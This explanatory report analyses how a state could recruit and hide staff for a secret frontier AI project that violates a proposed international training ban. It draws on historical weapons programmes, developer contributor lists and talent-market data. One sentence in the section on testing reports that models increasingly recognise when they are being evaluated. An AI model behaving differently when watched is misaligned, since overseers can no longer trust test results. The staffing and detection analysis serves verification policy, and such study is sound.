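# Recruiting and retaining researchers for a secret AI project

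## What a secret AI project is and what it needs from its staff

A secret AI project is an effort to develop AI whose existence or true purpose a state hides from other states. It would most likely aim to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Like an open project, it would need data, electricity, a great deal of compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised AI chips, for training and running models) and people who know how to use them. People are harder to control than chips because they have former colleagues, families and opinions about the work. A government running such a project could neither advertise for staff nor let them talk about their jobs.

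As far as outsiders can tell, staffing a secret AI project is still a hypothetical problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change once governments understood the geopolitical stakes. The evidence on how a state would staff one is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from older secret programmes, especially for nuclear and biological weapons, and from today's open market for AI researchers.

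### What exactly is secret

A state can hide a project's existence, run the project openly but lie about its purpose, or disclose its existence and purpose and keep only the findings secret. Hiring is very different in each case.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed its atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual example of a project whose existence was hidden. According to the American broadcaster PBS, the government kept both the place and its work from the public. The National Park Service's *Los Alamos* says that no one mentioned the town by name and that people called it "Site Y" or "The Hill". Piccolo (2022), in *Guarding Science*, describes a barbed-wire fence nearly ten feet high around the laboratory and town, soldiers at the gates day and night, and birth certificates that gave the address as P.O. Box 1663. Residents had to register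 their travel plans before they left. Many of the scientists did not officially know what they were building, although some had worked it out by 1945.

Security at Los Alamos still had gaps. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, remembered holes in the fence that a man could walk through standing up. The Nuclear Museum tells of delivery men for the mail-order firm Sears & Roebuck who became suspicious when a dozen baby bassinets were all bound for the same post office box, even though nobody on the staff had said anything.

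A weapons programme inside a drug company works differently, because the company has a name, an address and a plausible reason to employ scientists. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons work this way, under a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, and lied only about what some of the employees did. This form of secrecy suits AI rather well, because the permitted and hidden activities can look so alike from outside. A data centre that runs an existing chatbot may also be able to train the chatbot's successor.

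A classified laboratory can also be publicly known. Los Alamos has been since the war ended in 1945. The fences around the town came down in February 1957, but as Piccolo notes, the laboratory still vets its people and checks their badges. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, recruits on the public web. One of its job advertisements offers relocation assistance, mentions a place on Glassdoor's list of best employers for 2026, and requires a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's permission to see classified information. The federal background investigation takes place after the laboratory has picked its candidate.

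By the definition above, a project is covert when a state conceals the project or its purpose. A laboratory that hides only its findings isn't covert. Most leading AI companies also guard their training methods, and they aren't usually called secret projects. Concealing a project or its purpose also makes honest recruitment impossible. Livermore can describe the job it wants done, but a cover organisation can only advertise a job somewhat different from the real one, and a project that officially does not exist can't advertise at all.

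### What the work consists of

A frontier model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. An automated training process adjusts them little by little until the model does well at its tasks, but people have to oversee the process while it runs.

Staff first prepare the data by gathering text, code and images, removing duplicates and low-quality material, and deciding how much of each kind to use. They also generate new material, including practice problems whose answers a program can check. Few of these choices have a standard answer, and people who have seen earlier attempts fail make better ones.

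Running the compute takes its own specialists. Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 on those sixteen chips would have taken nearly six years. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once, and engineers have to split one calculation across all of them, keep the parts synchronized, and recover when hardware fails mid-run.

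In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous dataset. Post-training is any training that follows, such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attempts. Researchers choose the model's architecture and training algorithms, and they test their ideas in small experiments before risking a large run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites practitioners who report that many ideas which look good at small scale do poorly at large scale, so somebody must judge which ones deserve an expensive large run. Early research takes little hardware. Scher also cites work by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had arrived at about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide.

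Testing comes last, and developers cannot skip it, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Staff have to find out afterwards by giving it problems and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

A covert project short of chips also has more reason than an open one to want good researchers, because they can partly make up for the shortage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A project with a fixed, hidden stock of chips that kept up this pace could do after three years what would have taken 27 times as many chips at the start. It almost certainly wouldn't keep up, because the historical rate comes from a whole field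 of researchers who publish and copy one another. A few hundred people working in secret should expect to manage only part of it.

How much more is unclear. Scher points out that no public evidence shows how much compute, rather than human effort, limits frontier research. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research within several years, although in June 2026 he still described humans as important to it.

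### The agreements a state might break

A government might want a secret AI project for ordinary military reasons. It has a much stronger motive to hide the project if it has promised other governments that it will not have one.

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that regards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. They have drafted the text of such a promise. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, in which each holds a veto, and a technical body under the Council would run the system day to day. The central rules concern the size of training runs:

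| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it three times over. To make the limits enforceable, the draft would give each country 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing. It also bans research that would get around the limits, such as more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last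 resort, action to disrupt their projects.

All of this depends on verification, the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others comply. Scher uses the word more broadly, to cover anything that gives one party justified confidence in another, including measures that prevent violations. Under the draft, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consensus of the Executive Council. The Council starts with two members, so either of them could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Violations would then have to be detected in other ways, and the draft leaves room for each country's intelligence services and for insiders willing to report. It also lists covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the reasons the whole agreement might fail.

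No agreement of this kind exists yet, and governments are nowhere near signing this one. The draft concedes that the political will is missing, and events in the autumn of 2026 point in several directions. Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the same week. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of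 the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a far more modest arrangement for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported.

Scher names three kinds of potential violator. The first is a covert state project, run by people who are very good at security, perhaps with secret data centres, and perhaps entirely unknown to the inspectors. He calls this a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, after the wartime programme that built Los Alamos. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is excellent at AI, generally obeys the law, and has a known location. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with little money, who might carry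 on out of conviction but would progress slowly unless they found a new approach.

Only the covert state faces the full staffing problem. An established company already has its researchers, and inspectors know where to find them. A rogue academic has few colleagues to worry about. A state that wants frontier results in secret has to recruit a large and unusual group of people without outsiders noticing. It might reduce the recruiting by quietly ordering a known company to carry on its work. It would then be hiding the purpose of the work rather than the organisation, but everyone involved would still have to keep quiet.

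### Why every hire cuts both ways

A project moves faster with more and better people, but they are scarce. Scher thinks the number who matter to frontier development is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. A ban would shrink the number willing to help. He guesses that making the work a crime would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. A government could promise its own recruits that they would never face prosecution at home, but they might still think the work was wrong.

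Each recruit can refuse, leave or talk. Even a refusal can harm the project, because the person may by then know that the job exists. Someone who leaves takes what they have learned with them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that some insiders would themselves fear superintelligence, and their draft offers asylum to those who report a violation and to their families.

At any fixed risk per person, a larger staff is more likely to expose the project. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each member of staff has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for a staff of *n*, or about 10% a year with 100 people, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Real people are not independent. A single frightening test result could lead twenty people to reveal the project in the same week,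 while a close-knit and carefully chosen team might keep the secret for years.

Los Alamos shows that a large project can be hidden from the public. By the end of the war, five thousand people shared its post office box, and the American public still did not know that the laboratory existed. But the secrecy lasted only a little over two years, during a war that most of the staff wanted to win. It also failed against Soviet intelligence, which had informants inside the laboratory, and a state breaking an agreement most needs to hide its project from foreign intelligence services.

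A government can try to reduce the risk per person by investigating recruits more thoroughly, keeping them in one place, or telling each of them less. These measures will either force it to turn away candidates or slow the research.

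## Headcount needed to build a frontier AI model

The best estimate from published staff lists is that a few hundred researchers and engineers can build a model close to the frontier. This estimate is rough because developers rarely disclose how many people worked on a particular model. A covert project would also need guards, vetting officers and hardware technicians, some of whom an open company can hire through contractors or do without.

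### Counting the contributors

Many developers end a technical report with the names of the people who worked on the model. DeepSeek's lists are especially useful because they separate technical staff from everyone else. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, lists 465 people under research and engineering and about 126 under business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from five months earlier, lists 270 and 48.

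Nothing suggests that the newer model needed 195 more researchers. It has about a third of the parameters of V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, and its base version performs about as well in DeepSeek's own tests. The company had been hiring: *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) reported in June that DeepSeek meant to at least double every department. A contributor list is therefore better evidence of the developer's size than of the number of people the model required.

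Moonshot, another Chinese developer, is an example of how small a company near the frontier can be. Liu Mo (2026), who profiled it for the magazine *Renwu*, reported just over 300 employees in March, with an average age under 30. KrASIA, in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, also gave a figure of about 300, roughly a tenth the size of many large technology companies. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released early in 2026, has a long author list for a company that size. Two parts of the list, from Bai to the first Li as cited in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) and from Xing to Zu as cited in *VTC-Bench* (2026), together contain more than 170 names. Moonshot apparently credited most of its staff, and perhaps some outsiders.

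In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, compared it to Claude Fable, one of the leading American models, though he was reporting on Moonshot's own release. Moonshot's staff had probably grown by then. The K2.5 list has ten names alphabetically between Ke Huang and Aidi Li, while the K3 list, as *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) cites it, has eighteen, including nine of the original ten.

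OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in 2023 and Meta's on Llama 3 in 2024 each credited hundreds of people. The citation for DeepSeek-V3 in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) lists more than 100 names, in alphabetical order, before it reaches X. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists more than 80 before the end of H, and Gemma is only Google's family of smaller, open models.

Other developers credit far fewer people. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describe two generations of a South Korean model, the second with government support. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the phone maker Xiaomi, and *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes code.

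| Model | Date | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 465 in research and engineering, about 126 in business and compliance |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 40 technical, 3 in business and compliance |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | More than 80 before the letter I |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | March 2026 | 38, including 8 core contributors |
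| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | More than 170, at a company of about 300 |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 60, including 25 core contributors |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | 57 core contributors, plus teams thanked without names |

### Why the lists mislead

An alphabetical list of contributors gives the same weight to someone who spent a year on the model and someone who helped for a week. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is listed as a contributor to Gemma 4, though he presumably didn't spend most of his time on it. The categories are also imprecise. DeepSeek listed six people under research and engineering in April and under business and compliance in September.

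Adding up team sizes can inflate the total further. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, lists 11 people for pre-training data, 17 for mid-training data and 30 for post-training data. Those 58 entries cover only 35 people, because many worked on more than one stage and seven worked on all three.

Author lists probably omit more people than they add as padding. For *DeepSeek-V4*, annotators compared the model's answers with a competitor's on 30 professional tasks, without knowing which model wrote which. The author list has no category for them. DeepSeek thanks its testers in one line and names one person. For V4.1-Flash, it also collected working sessions and feedback from outside companies that used its models, and turned them into training tasks. Xiao and colleagues thank seven other Xiaomi teams, including its data platform and cloud software teams, and everyone else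 they did not list.

These lists also have no heading for the people who guard the data centre, repair its cooling or replace its broken chips. Some may be counted under engineering. Others work for a landlord or a cloud company, so they would not appear in a research paper.

Frontier developers also rely on earlier work by outsiders. To build V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek rebuilt its web crawler's collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, graded documents with a small model that other researchers had released, and trained the new model with optimisation methods from the open literature. Hundreds of people contributed to V4.1-Flash in this way without having heard of it. A covert project can use the same resources for free as long as others keep publishing them. It can also take a finished model and train it further, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish their weights. *SLAI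 T-Rex* reports further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The draft agreement described earlier would limit further training of existing models because a covert project could use this shortcut.

### The work by function

Data work takes up a large share of the staff. Baek and colleagues list 20 data engineers for A.X K2, against 18 model engineers. DeepSeek's account of V4.1-Flash describes the kind of work data engineers do. DeepSeek's crawler had favoured pages of text over pages with pictures, so the team collected the data again. They removed writing by weaker AI models and poor machine translations, ran filters that needed little computation before more demanding ones, and settled on a mixture of seven parts text to one part text with images. Experts from other fields helped to define what counted as good material.

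Pretraining staff design the model and monitor its training. They test designs in a series of small runs of increasing size, then commit to one. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces that a model's input is split into. Its designers also had to choose the learning rate, which is how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. They held it steady for the first 28 trillion tokens, lowered it gradually until 40 trillion, and kept it low to the end. A bad choice of learning rate can waste weeks of training on thousands of chips.

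The training infrastructure team writes the software that makes those thousands of chips work as one machine. DeepSeek has built its own file system and low-level routines for matrix multiplication. Baek and colleagues list only two people under high-performance computing. Model engineers or an outside supplier probably did some of this work, since it seems like too much for two people.

Cluster operation, the physical side of the same job, involves replacing failed parts, checking the cabling and keeping the power and cooling running day and night. DeepSeek lists operations and maintenance as one of its seven job categories, but it doesn't publish the size of that team, and neither do the others. The evidence on headcount is weakest for this function, and a covert project can't easily leave the work to a contractor.

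For reinforcement learning, staff build tasks for the model to practise on. DeepSeek defines a task as a problem, an environment to attempt it in and a way of checking the result. In its coding pipeline, one AI agent picks a software project and designs a task, another sets up the environment, several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for mistakes or ways to cheat. Tasks that fail inspection go to a repair agent and are then inspected again. People build and supervise this pipeline, and AI agents already save them a lot of manual work. The largest of *K2-Horizon*'s three data teams, with 30 people, works on post-training data.

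Evaluation can occupy almost any number of people. To test V4, more than 50 DeepSeek engineers supplied about 200 programming tasks from their own work, of which the evaluators kept 30. Another 85 developers and researchers answered a survey on whether the model was good enough to be their main coding assistant (52% said yes, and another 39% leaned that way). DeepSeek also compared V4 with Google's Gemini on 3,170 everyday writing requests and 2,837 creative ones. A covert project could skip much of this, since it has no customers who want marketing proposals. It would still have to test for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, perhaps more carefully than a company would, because it would have no outside users to find what its testers missed.

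### Would a few dozen exceptional people be enough?

A secret project could hide its staff fairly easily if a few dozen brilliant people were enough to build a frontier model. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from the newsletter Interconnects, gives some support to the idea that a small team could do it. It advises keeping the core language-modelling team small even as the company around it grows, because decisions about a model depend on one another and the people making them have to talk constantly, ideally in the same room. Adding people helps only where the work can be separated from the rest.

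The contributor lists are consistent with this. A.X K1 had 25 core contributors, 18 of whom also worked on A.X K2. The full list shrank from 60 names for A.X K1 to 43 for A.X K2. Yang and colleagues name only eight core contributors to IQuest-Coder-V1.

Small teams can also copy well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI suggests that merely learning that something can be done prompts others to work on it, as may have happened when several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own.

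But a core team includes only the staff who make the central decisions. Xiaomi's 57 core contributors could rely on the data and cloud teams of a large company. The AlphaFold group had a clear goal, and AlphaFold 2 was a much smaller system than a modern language model. IQuest-Coder-V1 and the A.X models show that dozens of people can build a large language model, but not that they can build one of the best.

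The opposing claim is that frontier development depends on tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down, and that this knowledge is spread across hundreds of people. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a good hint of this. Two of the methods DeepSeek used to keep training stable worked, but its researchers admit that they don't properly understand why. Anybody can copy the published methods, but the people most likely to know what to try when a method stops working are those who have watched runs fail.

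Researchers take such knowledge with them when they change employers. Fuli Luo, who co-wrote the DeepSeek-V3 paper, is now the corresponding author on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Epoch AI lists moves between laboratories and gossip among the ways methods spread. A few well-chosen recruits might therefore bring a lot of this knowledge with them.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that no small group holds all the knowledge needed to build a frontier model. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's finding that at least five core researchers had left since the second half of 2025, from areas including base models and reasoning. DeepSeek still released V4 and then V4.1-Flash. This evidence is limited, because some of those who left had already done their work on V4, and outsiders can't tell how much better the models would have been if they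 had stayed.

DeepSeek also attributes essentially all of the post-training gains in V4.1-Flash to better tasks and environments, and none to new algorithms. That kind of progress depends on a lot of competent engineering rather than one brilliant idea.

The small-team view seems right about leadership but wrong about total headcount. A few dozen people could direct a covert project and might extend a published model by themselves, but keeping up with the frontier has so far taken a few hundred. Moonshot's 300 is the lowest figure with good evidence, though it may not be the minimum, since a company with money and plenty of applicants has no reason to find out how few people it needs.

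### From an open developer to a covert one

Suppose a state wanted a secret team equivalent to the one behind DeepSeek-V4. The calculation below starts from that model's author list, and every later row is an assumption.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone on DeepSeek-V4's list | 318 |
| Drop most business and compliance staff, keeping 10 for finance and purchasing | −38 |
| Drop a fifth of research and engineering, for work on the chatbot and other products | −54 |
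| Add annotators, subject experts and testers | +40 |
| Add operators for the chips, power and cooling | +40 |
| Add guards | +40 |
| Add vetting and counter-intelligence officers | +15 |
| Add staff for housing, transport, food and medical care | +35 |
| Total | 396 |

Each guard or operator post needs several people because they work in shifts around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Eight guard posts therefore need 40 guards, and eight operator posts need 40 operators.

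The covert version is about a quarter larger than the open one, even though it has a fifth fewer researchers and engineers. Cutting sales and public relations saves few positions because a lean AI developer has few such staff (DeepSeek's whole business and compliance list was 15% of the total in April). Secrecy also requires jobs that an open company doesn't have.

The total depends a good deal on the location and number of sites. An existing military base already has many of the guards and cooks, so the project might add only 300 people of its own. Spreading the chips over four sites, each with eight guard posts, would take 160 guards instead of 40, not counting any extra operators.

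### Three illustrative staffs

Later sections apply the same measure to three illustrative covert projects of different sizes, none of which describes a known programme.

| | 200 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 140 | 450 | 1,500 |
| Annotators, subject experts and testers | 10 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Operators of chips and buildings | 15 | 120 | 700 |
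| Guards, vetting and counter-intelligence | 20 | 150 | 900 |
| Administration and support | 15 | 130 | 900 |

The project of 200 would rely on talented staff and on other people's work. It would start from a published model, use a site that another part of the government already guards and maintains, and concentrate on a few improvements. It would have fewer researchers than any developer known to have come near the frontier, so it would probably fall behind unless it chose its improvements very well.

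With 1,000 people, a state could employ about as many researchers and engineers as DeepSeek credited in September 2026 and also run its own site. This is the most natural size for a state that has to do everything itself and doesn't want to depend on a steady supply of foreign models.

The largest version is a national programme of 1,500 researchers and engineers, on the scale of wartime Los Alamos. It could run several research teams in parallel and survive the loss of one. Its staff would be a noticeable share of the world's frontier researchers by Scher's estimate, so their absence from public life would be easier to spot.

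At the invented rate of exposure used earlier, the smallest project would have about an 18% chance of coming to light within a year, far below the figures for 1,000 and 5,000 people. The calculation uses the same risk for a cook as for a chief scientist. In the largest project, 3,500 of the 5,000 people are not researchers or engineers, and many of them need never learn what the chips are for, but all of them can see that the site is fenced off and could reveal that much.

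## The world supply of people who can do the work

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a few thousand people work on frontier models, tens of thousands do related research, and millions have some training in AI. They made the estimate because their draft agreement would have governments track the researchers most able to break it.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A remark in an interview |
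| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, plus an allowance for companies without them |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Not explained |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of online platforms and courses |

Writing alone in 2026, Scher considered tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant to frontier development.

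### How firm the estimates are

Very little evidence supports the figure of hundreds. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. His number describes whom he would trust with an enormous budget, not how many people a project needs, and he probably knows American researchers better than Chinese ones. Still, it is consistent with the small core teams that some developers credit.

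The estimate of 5,000 has better support. The contributor lists for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 add up to 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their researchers to be counted. Google's list for Gemini 1.5 has 1,135 of the names, about two-fifths. AI companies, including DeepSeek, have grown since then, so the number is probably now above 5,000.

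The figure of 70,000 conference attendees is harder to check. KrASIA reported that roughly 25,000 people attended NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, in 2025. A total of 70,000 across several conferences is therefore plausible, but it would count many people more than once and include recruiters as well as researchers.

Author counts are a better guide than attendance. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and The Economist found almost 4,000 authors in a random sample of 600 of them. That rate implies about 35,000 author credits for the whole conference, but somewhat fewer people, because some wrote several papers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an older count that found 22,400 authors across 21 conferences. So there are probably tens of thousands of people who publish good AI research, though many of them have never helped to train a large model.

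The sizes of the two largest groups are of little use for judging who could staff a covert project. The million hardware employees include everyone at Samsung, and the estimate for basic knowledge draws on figures such as the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

A state might look for overlooked talent outside the AI companies. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 consultancies with 3.27 million employees in total have about 1,100 capable machine-learning researchers, or one employee in 3,000, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165. Schons and colleagues wanted to find more people for AI safety work. They scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, and checked these methods against 585 profiles rated by human reviewers.

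The method is crude. It found nine such researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, a figure Schons and colleagues call implausible, and it probably misses people in countries where few use LinkedIn. Schons and colleagues also gave eight organisations a three-day research task, and three scored above 90%. But even the highly competent consultancies preferred to have an outside researcher set the direction. A state could apparently find good engineers this way more easily than it could find people to lead them.

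### Where they trained and where they work

China educates more of the field's researchers than the United States does. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, looked up the careers of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, using each person's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29% of those authors had started in China and 20% in the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones.

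By 2022 the American share of workplaces had fallen to 42%, and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference and reported that 51% of authors had started in China and 12% in the United States. A different conference in 2026 showed a similar pattern. The United States accounted for about 32% of its papers, and mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

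Conference papers probably understate America's strength in frontier work. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models. These companies' staff know a great deal that never appears at a conference, and they are the people a covert project would most want to recruit.

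Nobody has a reliable total for each country. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, while The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* claims China has more active researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. The two are probably counting different people. The AI Index puts the number of American "authors and inventors" at 220,520, but ThePrint (2026) points out that Zeki, which supplied the figure, doesn't cover China. For China, Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* gives 30,000 active researchers, and *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025), from the news site TMTPost, gives 52,000.

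Researchers who have settled in a country tend to stay there. MacroPolo's sample included 100 people who had started in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Most stayed despite years of visa trouble, failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists and worsening relations between the two governments. The ten who went to Chinese institutions were an influential group, though, and included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

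The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, although more still enter than leave (Fortune, 2026).

A covert project would therefore have to recruit mainly from people already living in its own country. China has a large and mostly home-grown pool. The United States has more people with frontier experience, but about 35% of the NeurIPS authors at its institutions took their first degree in China, which would complicate security clearance. Other countries would struggle to recruit. India and Germany each have around 50,000 authors and inventors by Zeki's count, but all six contributor lists behind the estimate of 5,000 came from American or Chinese companies.

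### What the scarcest people cost

Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even so, he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI (Axios' *AI+*, 2026).

Researchers below the highest-paid tier still earn far more than a government salary. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that tracked 42,000 AI researchers through two decades of American employment records. The study found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

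A rich state could match this. Paying an extra $1.5 million a year to all 140 researchers and engineers in the smallest illustrative project would cost $210 million, and doing the same for the 1,500 in the largest would cost $2.25 billion. Both figures overstate the cost, because few of the staff would belong to the top 1%. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford figures quoted by Fortune. Explaining the money would be harder than finding it, since a supposed civil servant earning more than $1.5 million a year would attract attention.

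Researchers want things besides money. Sheehan and Zhuang say that Chinese researchers abroad can now do frontier work at home, in their own language. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of New York Times reporting, lists research funding, infrastructure and relocation packages alongside salaries among China's attractions. A covert employer could offer all of these. Infrastructure might be its biggest draw, because a university researcher may never get to use thousands of chips.

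A secret project couldn't offer public credit or an easy move to a competitor. It would have to appeal instead to patriotism, the importance of the work, or fear of a rival state. It could also order people to take part, but a conscripted researcher can work slowly or badly without anyone being able to prove it.

If an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose made frontier research illegal, the companies now bidding for researchers would stop, and a secret project might be the only place left to do the work. A state could then pay less than today's salaries. But other governments could make competing offers. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so they had less reason to sell their skills. Something similar for AI researchers would give a covert project's candidates a comfortable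 and legal alternative.

### Few candidates, and colleagues who notice

World totals make recruitment look easier than it would be. Three of the six lists are Chinese (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2), and together they contain 544 names. The illustrative project of 1,000 people needs 450 researchers and engineers, equal to more than four-fifths of those names. Chinese developers have grown since, but taking 450 experienced people from them would still badly damage the companies the state relies on for its open AI industry.

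The pool shrinks again when it is limited to people willing to do the work. Scher guesses that under a ban, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the 5,000 technical staff shrank by as much, a covert project would have 50 to 500 candidates worldwide, before any loyalty checks. Legal protection might raise the number at home, perhaps by a lot, but from a low base.

People in a small field also know each other. They have written papers together, shared supervisors and tried to hire one another. Shazeer's move was public within days. Sheehan and Zhuang found current positions for all 100 people in their sample after six years, using little more than LinkedIn, personal websites and recent papers. If someone stopped appearing in these sources, the absence would be noticeable. Scher and colleagues think there are few enough top researchers that governments could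 track a significant fraction of them.

A gap in a researcher's publications proves little by itself, because people retire, fall ill or start companies, and the study of 42,000 researchers found that those who move to industry publish less. But the recruits who could contribute most to a covert project are usually the ones whose absence most people would notice.

### Can a state train its own?

A state that can wait a few years could avoid much of this by hiring talented graduates before they become well known. The supply is growing quickly. Attendance at NeurIPS was more than six times as high in 2025 as in 2015, and TMTPost puts the number of researchers in China at 52,000, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of graduates in AI-related subjects was growing faster in China than in the United States, where demand seemed to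 be growing faster than supply.

DeepSeek is the natural test of this idea. In the usual account, it caught up with American companies by relying on young, little-known people from Chinese universities. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* even says that the whole team was educated in China.

DeepSeek drew more than half of its research team from people with no foreign training. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could establish, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, while 49 had spent time at an American one, usually for a single year. A follow-up from the Hoover Institution (2026) covered seven papers and found a similar proportion: 145 of 271 people had only Chinese affiliations.

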